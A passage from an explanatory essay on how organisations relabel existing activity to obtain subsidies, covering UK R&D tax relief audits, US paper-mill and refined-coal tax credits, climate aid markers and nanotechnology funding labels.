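In the second sample, 49 percent of claims were correct, 30 percent came from companies that had done no qualifying R&D, and 21 percent came from companies that had done some but claimed too much. Most claims from companies with no qualifying R&D probably involved relabelling, since officers rarely found signs of fraud and the companies had usually spent the money on something. Excessive claims are harder to classify. A software company might have included its sales staff, which is relabelling, but it might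 instead have made an arithmetic mistake or included a genuine research cost that the relief does not cover.

HMRC does not publish a separate figure for relabelling. For small companies in 2021–22, the relabelling that officers could detect therefore accounted for less than 25.8 percent of the relief. The true share could be higher if some companies described routine work well enough to pass an audit, or lower if officers rejected genuine research. HMRC runs the relief and employs the inspectors, so its audits are not independent recoding.

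### Lower rates and closer checks

The government changed several parts of the scheme at nearly the same time. In April 2023 it reduced the relief for small companies. Most loss-making companies could now receive about 19 pence in cash for each pound of qualifying spending, down from about 33 pence. HMRC believed that the scheme's generosity had encouraged abuse, and expected the cut to reduce it.

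From August 2023, every claimant also had to complete an "additional information form" about its projects and costs, and name a responsible company officer and any adviser involved. About half of claimants had previously sent no supporting information. HMRC increased its R&D compliance staff from about 100 in 2020–21 to more than 500, and in 2023–24 it checked 17 percent of claims, up from 10 percent a year earlier. From April 2024 it stopped most advisers from receiving their clients' payments. In the same month the government merged the two schemes, keeping a higher rate only for loss-making small companies that devote a large part of their spending to R&D.

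In the simple model of relabelling, the lower rate reduces the subsidy s, the form makes ordinary work harder to disguise, and the extra staff raise the probability p of getting caught. All three should reduce relabelling, but they were introduced together, so we cannot tell from the fall in the error rate which of them worked.

The number of claims fell by more than half between 2020–21 and 2024–25. Leyton's *An examination of 2025's R&D Tax Credit Statistics* reproduces official figures of 87,180 claims for 2020–21 and 46,950 for 2023–24. Ingham (2026), in *R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent as SME claims drop*, reports an estimate of 40,325 for 2024–25. HMRC believes the information form was a key cause of the latest fall. Total relief still rose by 5 percent in 2024–25, to £8.2 billion, because large claims grew.

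Many of the missing claims were probably bad ones. When HMRC analysed the early part of the decline, it found the largest reductions in claims for less than £20,000 of spending and in sectors such as hospitality and entertainment, where it expects little R&D. But bad claims cannot account for the whole decline. Small-company claims fell by about 35,000 between 2021–22 and 2023–24. If 30 percent of the 71,805 claims for 2021–22 involved no R&D, as in the second sample, removing all of them would account for only about 21,500 of that fall. This calculation is rough, and late claims will narrow the gap a little, but it suggests that more than 10,000 of the missing claims came from companies that had done at least some qualifying research. Some of these companies may have stopped doing research, while others may have decided that a smaller refund was not worth the paperwork.

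HMRC is piloting "advance assurance", which lets companies settle doubts about a claim before making it. According to ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update*, the pilot is free, voluntary and open to small and medium-sized companies. It began on 18 May 2026 and will run for 12 months. A company can ask about up to two areas of its claim, according to HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes*. This could help a careful company that is unsure what counts as R&D, but a company that knows its claim is weak has little reason to volunteer.

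### Complaints from honest claimants

On the day after HMRC published its first sample, the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023) warned that genuine claimants should not suffer from the response. Advisers soon objected to HMRC's use of a power to correct tax returns without opening an enquiry or asking the company for an explanation. Tax Journal noted that HMRC had previously used this power for little more than arithmetical slips. In 2024 a committee of MPs said that HMRC was not doing enough to target serious fraud over honest mistakes, according to TaxWatch's *Are small businesses tax dodgers or tax victims?*

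HMRC's own figures partly support the complaints. Companies made 423 complaints about R&D checks in 2023–24, twice as many as the year before, and HMRC upheld 207 of the 475 it decided. But complaints mostly concern how officers behave, and a company can fairly complain about a two-year enquiry even if its claim was bad. HMRC's reviewers, who work separately from the original decision-makers, upheld the original decision in 214 of the 251 disputed cases they finished reviewing that year.

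Courts have overturned some refusals. In *Get Onbord v HMRC* (2024), a tax tribunal accepted a small company's claim for developing software to automate identity checks on customers. HMRC had treated the work as a routine use of existing technology. TaxWatch mentions several recent cases in which tribunals found that HMRC had wrongly excluded legitimate claims. It also mentions a 2025 case in which a small business kept more than £335,000 to which it had not been entitled. Few disputes reach a tribunal, since a lawyer can easily cost more than a small claim is worth.

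The advisory firm RCK Partners surveyed more than 250 finance chiefs at small and medium-sized companies that do R&D. Ingham (2026), in *Six in ten firms cut R&D spending after HMRC fraud crackdown*, reports that more than 60 percent had cut their R&D investment because of the reforms. Nearly a quarter had decided not to claim, including close to half of those with 250 to 499 staff. RCK has a commercial interest in the relief, and the government dismissed the survey as covering a tiny fraction of companies. The answers also don't separate the effect of tougher checks from that of lower rates. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how much research Britain lost, though it is consistent with the large fall in claims.

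### Evidence that the relief increased research

An audit can show whether a company did the research it claimed for, but not whether it would have done the same research without the relief. Economists have estimated how much extra research companies do because of the relief by comparing companies that a rule change affected differently.

*Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), by Dechezleprêtre, Einiö, Martin, Nguyen and Van Reenen, uses a change to the size limits for the small-company scheme. In 2008 Britain doubled the limit on staff from 250 to 500 and the limit on assets from €43 million to €86 million. The paper compares companies whose 2007 assets were just below €86 million with companies just above. Both groups had counted as large under the old rules, but only those below the new limit could get the more generous relief. Companies had little chance to arrange their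 2007 assets around a limit that did not yet apply, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar.

R&D roughly doubled among companies just below the limit, and their patents rose by about 60 percent, with no sign that patent quality declined. The effects lasted for up to seven years. An early version of the paper estimated that British business R&D from 2006 to 2011 would have been around 10 percent lower without the relief.

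The rise in patents is more convincing than the rise in reported R&D, because a company cannot obtain a patent by moving costs between accounts. British companies also didn't need patents to qualify for the relief, so they had less reason to file worthless ones than firms seeking certification under China's InnoCom programme. Patents rose by less than reported R&D, which could mean that some of the extra R&D was relabelled, or equally that additional research yields fewer patents than a company's best projects.

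Guceri found in *Will the Real R&D Employees Please Stand Up?* (2018) that British companies employed more R&D staff in response to the tax incentives. A company that merely relabels its costs has no need to hire researchers, so this is supporting evidence that the companies did more than relabel. It is weaker evidence than patents, because a company can change the job description of an engineer it already employs.

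Using tax records, Guceri and Liu (2019) estimated in *Effectiveness of Fiscal Incentives for R&D* that a 1 percent fall in the cost of R&D raised R&D spending by about 1.6 percent, which implies more than a pound of additional research for each pound of lost tax. However, the reported spending may include relabelled costs. In *Limits of Tax Regulation* (2019), Laplante, Skaife and colleagues found signs that companies in the United States classify ordinary operating costs as R&D in response to the research tax credit.

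### How both findings can be true

The audits and the patent study mostly describe different companies. A business with assets near €86 million has little in common with a restaurant claiming £4,000. In HMRC's second sample, claims for more than £1 million of spending made up almost half the value. Only 12 percent of that value was wrong, compared with 43 percent for claims of £100,000 to £250,000. The patent study also begins with the 2008 reform, well before the number of claims doubled.

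The two findings could both be true even if they covered the same companies in the same year. Suppose the government gives £100 million in relief and £25 million of it goes to relabelled work. If each pound of the remaining £75 million leads to £1.50 of extra research, the scheme produces £112.5 million of new research. That is more than the £100 million it costs, though without the relabelling it would have cost £75 million.

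## American tax credits for alternative fuel and refined coal

HMRC's auditors compare a company's work with the legal definition of R&D, but this check cannot catch work that fits the definition without serving its purpose. Definitional gaming of this kind cost billions of dollars under two American tax credits for cleaner fuel. Paper mills earned one by adding a little diesel to a fuel they already burned, and coal refiners earned the other by passing small-scale tests.

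### Diesel in the black liquor

Kraft mills make pulp by cooking wood chips in water and chemicals. This leaves black liquor, a liquid containing the parts of the wood that don't become paper. Mills had burned it for decades, partly for energy and partly to get their chemicals back. According to *Black Liquor; Calculating the Claim* (2010), an IRS legal memorandum, the industry recovers and reuses more than 95 percent of the chemicals. Mills therefore had good reason to burn black liquor without a subsidy.

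The Senate Finance Committee's *Prohibition on Alternative Fuel Credit and Alternative Fuel Mixture Credit* sets out the wording that the mills used. A business received 50 cents for each gallon of alternative fuel that it put into an "alternative fuel mixture". Alternative fuels included liquid fuel derived from biomass. The mixture had to contain at least 0.1 percent of a taxable fuel, such as diesel, and the business had to sell it as fuel or burn it itself. If the credit exceeded the fuel tax that the business owed, the IRS paid the difference in cash. The credit was not limited to transport, and the law did not cap claims.

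Black liquor on its own did not qualify because it was not a mixture, but a mill that added one gallon of diesel to 999 gallons of black liquor could claim $499.50. Some companies noticed this in late 2008. In January 2009 International Paper learned that the IRS had approved its registration as a fuel mixer, according to World of Print's *International Paper Provides Update on Alternative Fuel Credits* (2009). In March it received its first cheque, $71.6 million for about a month's fuel at 15 mills.

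The IRS still had to decide how much of the liquid qualified for the credit. Black liquor is about 40 percent water when it reaches the boiler, and some of the remaining solids are inorganic chemicals that absorb energy rather than supply it. In February 2010 the IRS's lawyers concluded that the whole volume qualified. They reasoned that the law required a fuel derived from biomass but did not require every component to come from biomass. They also noted that a federal tax on coal covers the moisture in the coal. If they had excluded the water, mills would have earned about 30 cents a gallon instead of 50.

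### The cost of the mixture credit

In spring 2009, the Associated Press reported that, before paper companies applied, the government had expected the alternative fuel credits to cost $61 million a year. By then, Congress's tax analysts had made a preliminary estimate of $3.3 billion, which was also too low. Natural Resources Canada's *U.S. tax credits continue to pay out* (2013) found $6.5 billion in the financial reports of 21 listed companies and estimated the total, including private companies, at around $9 billion, nearly 150 times the original projection.

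International Paper received $2.1 billion, Smurfit-Stone $654 million and Domtar $498 million. International Paper later argued that it owed no income tax on $1.7 billion of credits, which could bring it a further refund of up to $580 million, according to Project Finance's *Some Paper Companies*.

The public got very little cleaner energy for this money. IISD's *U.S. renewable energy tax credit pays pulp and paper mills* reports that the industry analyst Kevin Mason called the subsidy perverse because it paid mills for what they had always done. In the earlier cost formula, nearly all the spending was baseline and the real response was close to zero. The most direct change in what the mills burned was the addition of diesel, a fossil fuel.

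Companies and their workers defended the claims. A spokesman for the papermaker AbitibiBowater told the Associated Press that the government should reward rather than penalise mills for already using renewable energy. The steelworkers' union said that 25 mills had closed in two years and that the credit was the main reason some others had stayed open. The union may well have been right, but its argument is for rescuing an industry in a recession, and a rescue would not normally pay each company according to how much black liquor it burned.

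### How Congress closed the loophole twice

In 2009 the Senate Finance Committee considered a proposal to exclude any fuel derived from making paper or pulp. A House bill with the same aim did not get past committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB2967* (2009). The mixture credit expired at the end of the year, as the law already provided.

But mills had found a second credit, worth $1.01 a gallon, for producing biofuel from plant fibre. Congress excluded black liquor from it in the Reconciliation Act of 2010 by barring fuels with significant water, sediment or ash. Dead Tree Edition's *News Media and Congress Are Confused* (2010) quotes two leading senators' estimate that such a change would raise $24 billion over ten years.

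The exclusion covered only fuel sold or used after 2009. In a private ruling in July 2010, the IRS (2010) decided that black liquor from 2009 qualified for the larger credit. The law required the fuel to "meet" the registration requirements of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which registers only motor fuels and their additives. The IRS reasoned that a fuel meets the requirements if it doesn't have to be registered. Companies could then repay the 50-cent credit with interest and claim the larger one against their income tax. By 2013, 12 of the listed companies had gained about $800 million more from the second credit, according to Natural Resources Canada.

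### Small boilers and refined coal

Coal refiners usually work at the power plant that will burn the coal. They spray the coal with additives, often calcium bromide and cement kiln dust. The bromide helps turn mercury into a form that pollution controls can trap. Congress created a tax credit for refined coal in 2004, and by 2021 it was worth $7.38 a ton.

Prest and Krupnick (2019), in *How Clean is “Refined Coal”?*, describe how the conditions for the credit changed. At first, refining had to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 20 percent, cut either sulphur dioxide or mercury emissions by 20 percent, and raise the coal's market value by at least half. Hardly anyone claimed the credit. In 2008 Congress dropped the market-value condition and raised the required cut in sulphur dioxide or mercury to 40 percent.

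The IRS let refiners prove these emissions cuts at a working power plant, in a small pilot boiler or in a laboratory. *Refined Coal Production Tax Credit* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that refiners typically chose pilot tests. These ran at scales from 1:10,000 to beyond 1:100,000, although federal energy researchers said the effect on mercury was not well understood beyond 1:10. The refiner specified how the testing facility should treat and burn the coal, and the facility did not independently check that this matched conditions at the plant.

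Many refiners asked the IRS for a ruling before they claimed the credit. A senior official told GAO that reviewers largely had to accept the statements in these requests, because the office did not always have engineers who could check them. Claims grew from $9 million in 2010 to $1.6 billion in 2019, and totalled about $8.9 billion.

The sales terms suggest that power plants did not much value the cleaner coal. A refiner typically bought coal from the plant at cost, treated it, sold it back for 75 cents to $2 a ton less, and covered the loss with the tax credit.

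### What the smokestacks emitted

Prest and Krupnick, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, compared the required cuts with emissions at real plants. They combined the EPA's smokestack measurements with monthly records of the fuel each boiler burned. Their data cover 639 boilers at 287 plants from 2016 to 2018, and more than 90 percent of the coal burned for American electricity.

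A simple comparison of plants would mislead, since only 59 percent of the observations for boilers burning refined coal had sulphur controls, against 80 percent for ordinary coal. The economists therefore estimated an equation for each pollutant, which in simplified form is

Eᵢₜ = αᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼFⱼᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Eᵢₜ is boiler i's emissions in month t, and Fⱼᵢₜ is the energy content of the type j fuel it burns. The term αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between boilers, εᵢₜ is an error term, and βⱼ is the pollution from each additional unit of fuel j. The economists estimated βⱼ separately for boilers with and without pollution controls, and compared refined coal with ordinary coal. They repeated the analysis on 78 boilers that had burned both kinds, so that differences between plants could not explain the result.

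| Pollutant | Required cut | Measured cut, all boilers | Measured cut, boilers that burned both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOx | 20% | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| Sulphur dioxide | 40%, unless mercury falls by 40% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Mercury | 40%, unless sulphur dioxide falls by 40% | 24.1% | 28.2% |

These figures are for boilers with pollution controls. In boilers without mercury controls, which accounted for more than half of the mercury observations, refined coal cut mercury by 2.9 percent, which was not statistically significant. The apparent cut in sulphur dioxide could also be due to chance.

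For NOx alone, the economists could not rule out that refined coal achieved the full 20 percent cut across the 78 boilers. But a claimant also needed a 40 percent cut in sulphur dioxide or mercury, and they could rule out that refined coal met both requirements. They could make separate estimates for up to 48 boilers, depending on the pollutant, and none appeared to meet the whole standard.

### Whether the refiners broke the law

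The study supports the claim that the public missed out on cleaner air more strongly than the claim that refiners took the credit unlawfully. IRS rules require tests to hold a plant's operating conditions constant, apart from changes directly due to the refined coal. If a plant switched to refined coal and turned down its other pollution controls, the coal could pass the test while the plant emitted as much as before. Prest and Krupnick looked for such changes but found no significant ones. According to GAO, field tests also generally had to measure emissions before they reached any control device, whereas the study used smokestack emissions.

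Refiners told GAO that pilot tests were fairer because a power plant has too many variables to hold steady. Some also said plants refused field tests because EPA rules barred them from switching off their mercury controls. EPA officials replied that plants had to meet an average emissions limit and did not have to run the controls continuously.

The refiners still faced some legal risk. They had to declare, under penalty of perjury, that the coal "will result" in the required emissions cut when used to produce steam. Prest and Krupnick argue that refiners were thus promising more than a good test result. The IRS selected 26 returns for possible audit, and some audits examined whether the pilot results held at full scale. Tax secrecy rules kept GAO from reporting the audits' findings.

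### Costs and benefits of the coal credit

In their 2019 paper, Prest and Krupnick estimated the social cost at about $7 per ton, or about $900 million for 2017. Refining cost about $5 per ton, and the other $2 was the economic harm from raising taxes to pay for the credit. They valued the health benefits of the measured emissions cuts at $457 million, almost all from fewer early deaths due to fine particles.

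They also estimated that full cuts in NOx and sulphur dioxide would have been worth more than $3.6 billion, well above the cost. But 94 percent of that benefit came from sulphur dioxide, and the law let refiners cut mercury instead. If refiners had met the NOx and mercury targets at every plant, they would have complied with the law, but the measurable benefit would have been only about $0.2 billion. This figure is probably too low because the EPA could not put a value on all the harm from mercury. Still, better tests alone might not have made the credit worth its cost.

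The first estimate also assumed that plants would burn the same amount of coal without the credit. Resources' *Refined Coal Is Still No Bargain* describes a later simulation of the electricity system in 2030, in which cheaper refined coal kept some plants open longer and raised carbon dioxide emissions. In the published version of *How Clean is "Refined Coal"?* (2020), costs are more than seven times benefits. That ratio is less certain than the measured emissions because it depends on a forecast and on the price put on carbon, but both versions find that the credit's costs exceeded its benefits.

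### What a better definition would have cost

Congress could not easily pay for cleaner air or for fossil fuel left unburned, so it paid for things that usually accompany them. The mixture credit failed because it rewarded an input that mills were already using. The coal credit rewarded a test result that full-sized plants did not reproduce, much as a safety benchmark for AI can reward the wrong quality. More inspectors would not have saved the mixture credit, because the mills had diesel in their tanks, as the law required. Since their claims were lawful, the expected penalty pf in the earlier model of relabelling was zero. Even with diesel at $3 a gallon, a mill spent only about 0.3 cents to earn each 50-cent credit.

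Congress could easily have worded the mixture credit better. It could have limited the credit to vehicles, though this would have excluded a factory that replaced an oil furnace with one burning plant waste. Paying only for increases in alternative fuel use would have kept that factory eligible, but the IRS would then have needed each claimant's fuel history, and companies that had switched early would have received nothing, which was AbitibiBowater's complaint.

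The coal credit was harder to fix. Prest and Krupnick suggest that existing claimants submit emissions data from before and after the switch to refined coal, and that new ones run controlled experiments at power plants. The average plant burned roughly 2.7 million tons of refined coal a year, which earned about $19 million in credits, enough to fund a careful trial. But refiners had to renew their proof every six months, and results from a single boiler are noisy, so some effective refiners would have failed and some ineffective ones would have passed.

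The IRS would also have needed help from engineers at other agencies. Congress had required it to consult them for a carbon storage credit but not for refined coal. The original market-value condition would have taken much less expertise to check, since a buyer's willingness to pay more would have been some evidence that the coal was useful. That condition also kept almost everyone from claiming the credit, which may have been the right result.

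### Bills to revive the coal credit in 2026

The refined coal credit expired for most producers at the end of 2021, and the Congressional Research Service's *Fossil Fuel Tax Benefits* (2026) does not list it as a current tax benefit. *H.R. 7070* (2026), introduced in the House in January, and *S. 4112* (2026), introduced in the Senate in March, would restore it for coal produced and sold from 2026 through 2032. Neither bill changes the required emissions cuts or how refiners prove them. PolicyRisk's *HR7070* lists one cosponsor for the House bill and no recorded votes.

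GAO recommended in 2021 that, if Congress extended the credit, four agencies jointly review whether it works and improve the testing rules where necessary. The bills don't require that review before refiners can claim the credit again. They also leave the 2010 exclusion of black liquor unchanged.

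## Climate aid counted by the governments that give it

Paper mills and coal refiners had to claim their credits from a tax authority, which could refuse to pay, but governments that give climate aid decide for themselves which of their projects count. In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut greenhouse gas emissions (mitigation) and cope with a changing climate (adaptation). In 2024 countries set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. These promises work much like a safety floor at an AI company, since a government that is short of its total can label an existing irrigation scheme as climate aid instead of finding new money.

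Britain pledged £11.6 billion in climate aid over the five financial years to March 2026. It then cut its aid budget, and in 2023 ministers loosened the criteria for climate spending. This let them count more of the money already going to development banks, private-sector investment and countries such as Afghanistan and Sudan. For *UK relied on £2bn of ‘questionable accounting’ to hit its climate-aid goal*, Gabbatiss (2026) obtained the spending data through freedom of information requests. Britain had counted £12.8 billion in total, including about £2.1 billion that qualified only under the new criteria. Without the new criteria, it would have missed the target by £924 million. The relabelled money was about a sixth of the total and more than twice the shortfall. This comparison measures only the change in criteria, so it would miss any project that Britain had already mislabelled under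 the old ones.

### How a marker becomes a sum of money

Most donors start from the Rio markers, a scoring system that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, introduced in 1998. Officials in the donor country score a project 2 if climate is its principal objective, meaning that the donor would not have funded it otherwise. They score it 1 if climate is a "significant" objective, meaning that the project has another main purpose but the donor designed or adjusted it to help with climate too, and 0 ("not targeted") in all other cases. The first climate marker covered only mitigation, and donors began using a separate one for adaptation with their 2010 aid. A project earns the adaptation marker only if its documents explicitly state that objective and it includes specific measures to meet it.

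The OECD designed the markers to describe projects, not to add up money, but its databases count the full cost of every marked project. When governments report to the United Nations, most of them multiply the cost of "significant" projects by a coefficient that they choose themselves, which ranges from 0 to 100 percent.

Suppose a donor spends $100 million on a road, including $5 million for larger drains to cope with heavier rain. If the donor marks the road as "significant", it counts as $100 million in the OECD's databases and, if the donor applies a coefficient of 40 percent, as $40 million in its report to the UN. A donor that counted only the drains would report $5 million. The label may be honest, but a government short of its target can add $40 million to its reported climate finance by spending $5 million on drains.

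### Reading the projects again

Donors publish a short description of each project, so outsiders can recode the projects themselves. In *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010, published in *World Development* in 2011) recoded 636,962 projects that 21 donors funded between 1995 and 2008. Donors had given 10,414 of them a climate marker. The researchers searched the descriptions for keywords, then read the matches and discarded most of them because the keywords appeared in unrelated contexts. Finally, they rechecked 8,854 projects that donors had marked but that were not on their own list.

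Belgium had marked a festival of love films and a project on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo as climate aid. Of the marked projects, 31 percent clearly had nothing to do with climate, and another 28 percent had descriptions too thin to judge. The share that failed rises to 59 percent if the unclear projects count as failures, and to 73 percent if the marker is read strictly, as covering only mitigation.

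Donors also left out 3,254 mitigation projects that they could have marked. A government trying to inflate its figures would be unlikely to overlook these, which suggests that many of the errors came from carelessness or confusion. However, donors did not have to use the markers until 2007, so some may not have filled in the form.

Michaelowa and Michaelowa also tested whether domestic politics affected the markers, after allowing for what each project did. For each additional percentage point of parliamentary seats held by green parties, the share of aid projects with a climate marker was 0.1 percentage points higher. In most estimates, a complete change from a right-wing to a left-wing government was associated with a fall in mislabelling of 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The researchers suggest that green voters make a climate label more valuable to any government, while left-wing governments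 are more inclined to fund real climate projects. Only 1.6 percent of all projects had a climate marker, so these effects are larger than they look. They are also uncertain, since the estimated effect of green seats on mislabelling fell by four fifths under a different statistical model. Countries with more effective bureaucracies mislabelled less, which again suggests that carelessness is part of the explanation.

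For *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* (2017), Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues read the descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had marked as adaptation for 2012, instead of relying on keywords. They found that 66 percent did not explicitly aim at adaptation and another 8 percent were too vague to classify. They could confirm $2.35 billion of the $10.1 billion that donors had marked. One of the rejected projects was the redevelopment of the Matavai resort on the Pacific island of Niue. Every donor except Canada had scored more than half of its projects too high.

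The team then sorted the projects by their actual purpose. It classed 56 percent as environmental work with no adaptation component, 14 percent as mitigation and 28 percent as unrelated to either. These shares total 98 percent and include no genuine adaptation, so they presumably describe only the rejected projects. If so, officials had often confused adaptation with environmental protection in general. Weikmans and colleagues think political pressure also played a part, but they rely on the Zurich study for evidence.

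Malte Toetzke and two colleagues automated the work in a 2022 article in *Nature Climate Change*, using a language model, ClimateFinanceBERT, to classify 2.7 million projects from about 20 years by their descriptions. One of the three, Egli, reports in *COP27* (2022) that they found around 40 percent less climate finance for 2016 to 2019 than donors had declared. They also found projects with clear climate relevance that donors had not counted. If the total includes these, donors must have mislabelled an even larger share of what they declared.

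### Where independent recoding fails

A recoder working from a short description may wrongly reject a project. Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022) estimated the effect of such errors in *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*. They trained a language model to imitate the coding by Weikmans's team, then ran it on 46,280 projects that five large donors had marked as adaptation between 2010 and 2019. The model gave 75 percent of them a lower score than the donor had.

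The charity CARE had meanwhile re-evaluated 117 projects with the help of experts who could read detailed project documents. CARE found that donors had scored about 22 percent of its projects too high, whereas the model put the figure for the same projects at 54 percent. Borst and colleagues used this difference to correct their main result. If W means that the model judges a project's marker too high, and C means that CARE's experts would, Bayes' theorem gives

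P(C) = P(W) × P(C|W) / P(W|C)

Here P(C|W) is the chance that CARE would object when the model flags a project, and P(W|C) is the chance that the model would flag a project when CARE objects. On CARE's projects, the ratio of the first to the second was about 0.43. Multiplying 75 percent by this ratio gives 32 percent, with a plausible range from 20 to 48 percent. The estimate fell by more than half once coders could see fuller documents. The corrected figure is rough because it assumes a ratio from a very small sample holds for tens of thousands of other projects.

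The model did worst on "significant" projects, which are the hardest to judge and make up nearly three quarters of the projects in the 2012 data. Human coders would probably disagree most about these too, but Weikmans's team had the resources for only one round of coding, so nobody knows how often a second coder would have disagreed with the first.

Short descriptions also distort comparisons between donors. The median length of Japan's descriptions was 78 characters, against 315 for the other four donors, which may partly explain why Japan appeared to mislabel so much. The median for all five grew from 231 characters in 2010 to 345 in 2019. Since the model's labels match donors' labels more often when descriptions are longer, mislabelling could appear to fall only because officials wrote more. A donor that knew how researchers checked its projects could also get more of them past the check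 by adding a sentence about drought to each description.

### What the OECD and the donors replied

The OECD responded to the Zurich study in 2010. As Weikmans and colleagues recount, it objected that keywords cannot capture every kind of climate project and that donors may have had more information than the public database contains. It also objected to counting a project of a few thousand dollars the same as one of $100 million, and to using data from the years when reporting was voluntary.

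These criticisms were fair, and the later comparison with CARE supported the one about missing information. But the 2017 study used no keywords, measured money as well as projects and covered a year when reporting was compulsory, and it still rejected most of the labels. According to the study, the officials who assign the markers in some countries know no more about a project than the database shows. The OECD's 2013 review found that the descriptions of "significant" projects seldom stated the adaptation objective explicitly, although its rules require this.

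Some donors checked their own labelling. A review of Swedish aid found that only half of the adaptation markers were correct, and Switzerland and Finland reported similar levels of error. These results are strong evidence against the donors, because reviewers working for a government presumably had access to its files and little reason to embarrass it.

### Counting mixed projects in full or in part

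Even if everyone agreed on the markers, the total would still depend on what share of each "significant" project they counted. The table applies three coefficients to the 2012 adaptation figures, first with the donors' markers and then with those of Weikmans's team.

| Share of each "significant" project counted | Total with the donors' markers | Total with the recoded markers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $10.1bn | $2.35bn |
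| 40 percent | $5.7bn | $1.7bn |
| 0 percent | $2.7bn | $1.2bn |

Choosing a different coefficient can therefore remove up to $7.4 billion without changing any markers, almost as much as the recoding removed. The often-quoted gap of nearly $8 billion also assumes that donors count "significant" projects in full, but many do not when they report to the UN. Counting those projects at 40 percent reduces the gap to about $4 billion.

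No single percentage is right for every project. The campaign group ONE uses 40 percent because many governments do, but its *The Climate Finance Files Methodology* calls the figure "quite arbitrary" and recommends estimating the climate share of each project separately. Several development banks already do this, so a road with a few drains is not counted entirely as climate finance. But the lender still makes the estimate. Islands Business' *Hundreds of World Bank climate projects have no direct connection to climate* describes research that found climate labels on loans for teaching quality in Mexican higher education and for healthcare for girls and women in Chad. World Bank officials replied that they build climate objectives into ordinary development lending and count only a percentage of a loan as climate finance. Their reply is reasonable if the percentages are small and accurate,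 but outsiders can't check that without access to the calculations.

Adaptation is especially hard to separate from other aid, since a clinic or higher farm incomes may help a village survive a drought even if nobody planned for climate change. *Measuring and tracking the flow of climate change adaptation aid* (Donner and colleagues, 2016) tested different accounting assumptions on aid to the Pacific islands. Explicit adaptation grew to only 3 or 4 percent of the aid, so the adaptation total depended heavily on how much of this unplanned, or "implicit", adaptation was included.

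### The gap in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent estimates of the gap between the reported and true value of climate finance mostly reflect how loans are counted, rather than mislabelling. Oxfam Aotearoa's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by around $100 billion* (2026) puts the true value in 2024 at $33 billion to $45 billion, against almost $137 billion reported. For 2022, Oxfam (2025) estimated $28 billion to $35 billion, against nearly $116 billion reported. The calculation includes a correction for exaggerated climate relevance, but its main step is to count a loan only for what it costs the lender compared with a loan on market terms. A market-rate loan for a solar farm would therefore add nothing to Oxfam's total, even though the solar farm is a climate project.

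In *The Climate Finance Files*, Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026) traced $60.4 billion paid in 2024, compared with $101.6 billion of public climate finance in the official statistics. Of the $41 billion difference, $11.9 billion was missing from the donors' own project records. Donors had committed the other $29.2 billion but not yet paid it out, and about half of this should follow in later years. A mislabelled project would still count in full towards the $60.4 billion if the donor had paid for it.

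Trends in the markers bear more directly on relabelling. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* reports that the share of bilateral aid with a climate marker has risen from 7 to 27 percent since 2009. It also mentions projects that donors relabelled as climate finance halfway through. Part of the rise must be real, because donors also started new climate projects. Wood and Leng's *Assessing Australia's allocation of climate adaptation aid* found that the share of Australian aid projects marked as adaptation had climbed rapidly since 2019, while total aid had not grown. Most of the increase was in "significant" projects, the category in which a donor can most easily add a label without changing much else.

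Devpolicy's *Assessing Australia's climate adaptation aid* notes that nobody audits what donors report to the OECD. In terms of the earlier model of relabelling, a donor's chance of getting caught and the penalty are both close to zero, apart from some embarrassment when researchers publish their results. Weikmans and colleagues propose that the recipient country and then an international committee should approve each label. A recipient government knows whether a road has larger drains, but it may hesitate to contradict the donor paying for it, so the committee would need project documents of its own.

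## How scientists fit their projects to a funded field

Donor governments can label aid after deciding to give it, but a scientist applying for a grant has to choose the label first and gets the money only if reviewers agree that the project suits the programme. According to Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley's *Hedging your bets*, the United States and the European Union made nanotechnology a priority around 2000 and increased its funding tenfold over five years. Many scientists and firms then had a reason to describe their existing work as nanotechnology.

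### Who counted as a nanotechnologist

The most widely used definition of nanotechnology is the control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Chemists and materials scientists had worked at that scale for decades. A chemist who already studied catalyst particles 20 nanometres wide could apply for the new money without changing the research or writing anything untrue. The funder would then have paid for research that would probably have happened anyway. A colleague whose particles were 400 nanometres wide would have had to stretch the definition, which was not difficult because people disagreed about what it covered. Granqvist and colleagues note that the label came to include established firms in textiles, sporting equipment and semiconductors, many with only a tenuous link to nanotechnology.

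Applicants were only partly responsible for this vagueness. *Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal, 2018) traces five communities involved in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005. Government officials and futurists, the core of the field, first widened its boundaries to attract money and prestige. The money drew in scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers, who widened the field further by claiming to belong to it. The core groups then began to narrow it because the newcomers threatened their access to funds.

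Woolley found in 2007 that only 298 of the 1,682 firms in five nanotechnology directories, or 18 percent, had any nanotechnology capability. But a directory entry requires very little from a firm, and the compiler may have added it without asking.

Granqvist and colleagues interviewed 59 executives at 51 firms between 2004 and 2006. They used product descriptions, patents and other documents to check whether each firm worked at 1 to 100 nanometres, and 20 did not. Among executives at those 20 firms, 25 percent claimed the label outright, and another 46 percent used it with some audiences and avoided it with others. One chief executive gave her company's full name, which included "Nano", when she wanted to create excitement, and only its initials when she did not.

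The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between a firm's capability and its use of the label, but 46 percent of executives at firms with the capability claimed the label, nearly twice the share at firms without it. With such a small sample, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. All the firms sampled already had some connection with nanotechnology, so the results don't apply to firms in general. Some executives refused a label they could have used honestly. One kept "nano" out of his company's name because he thought it would suggest that the company had nothing valuable to sell.

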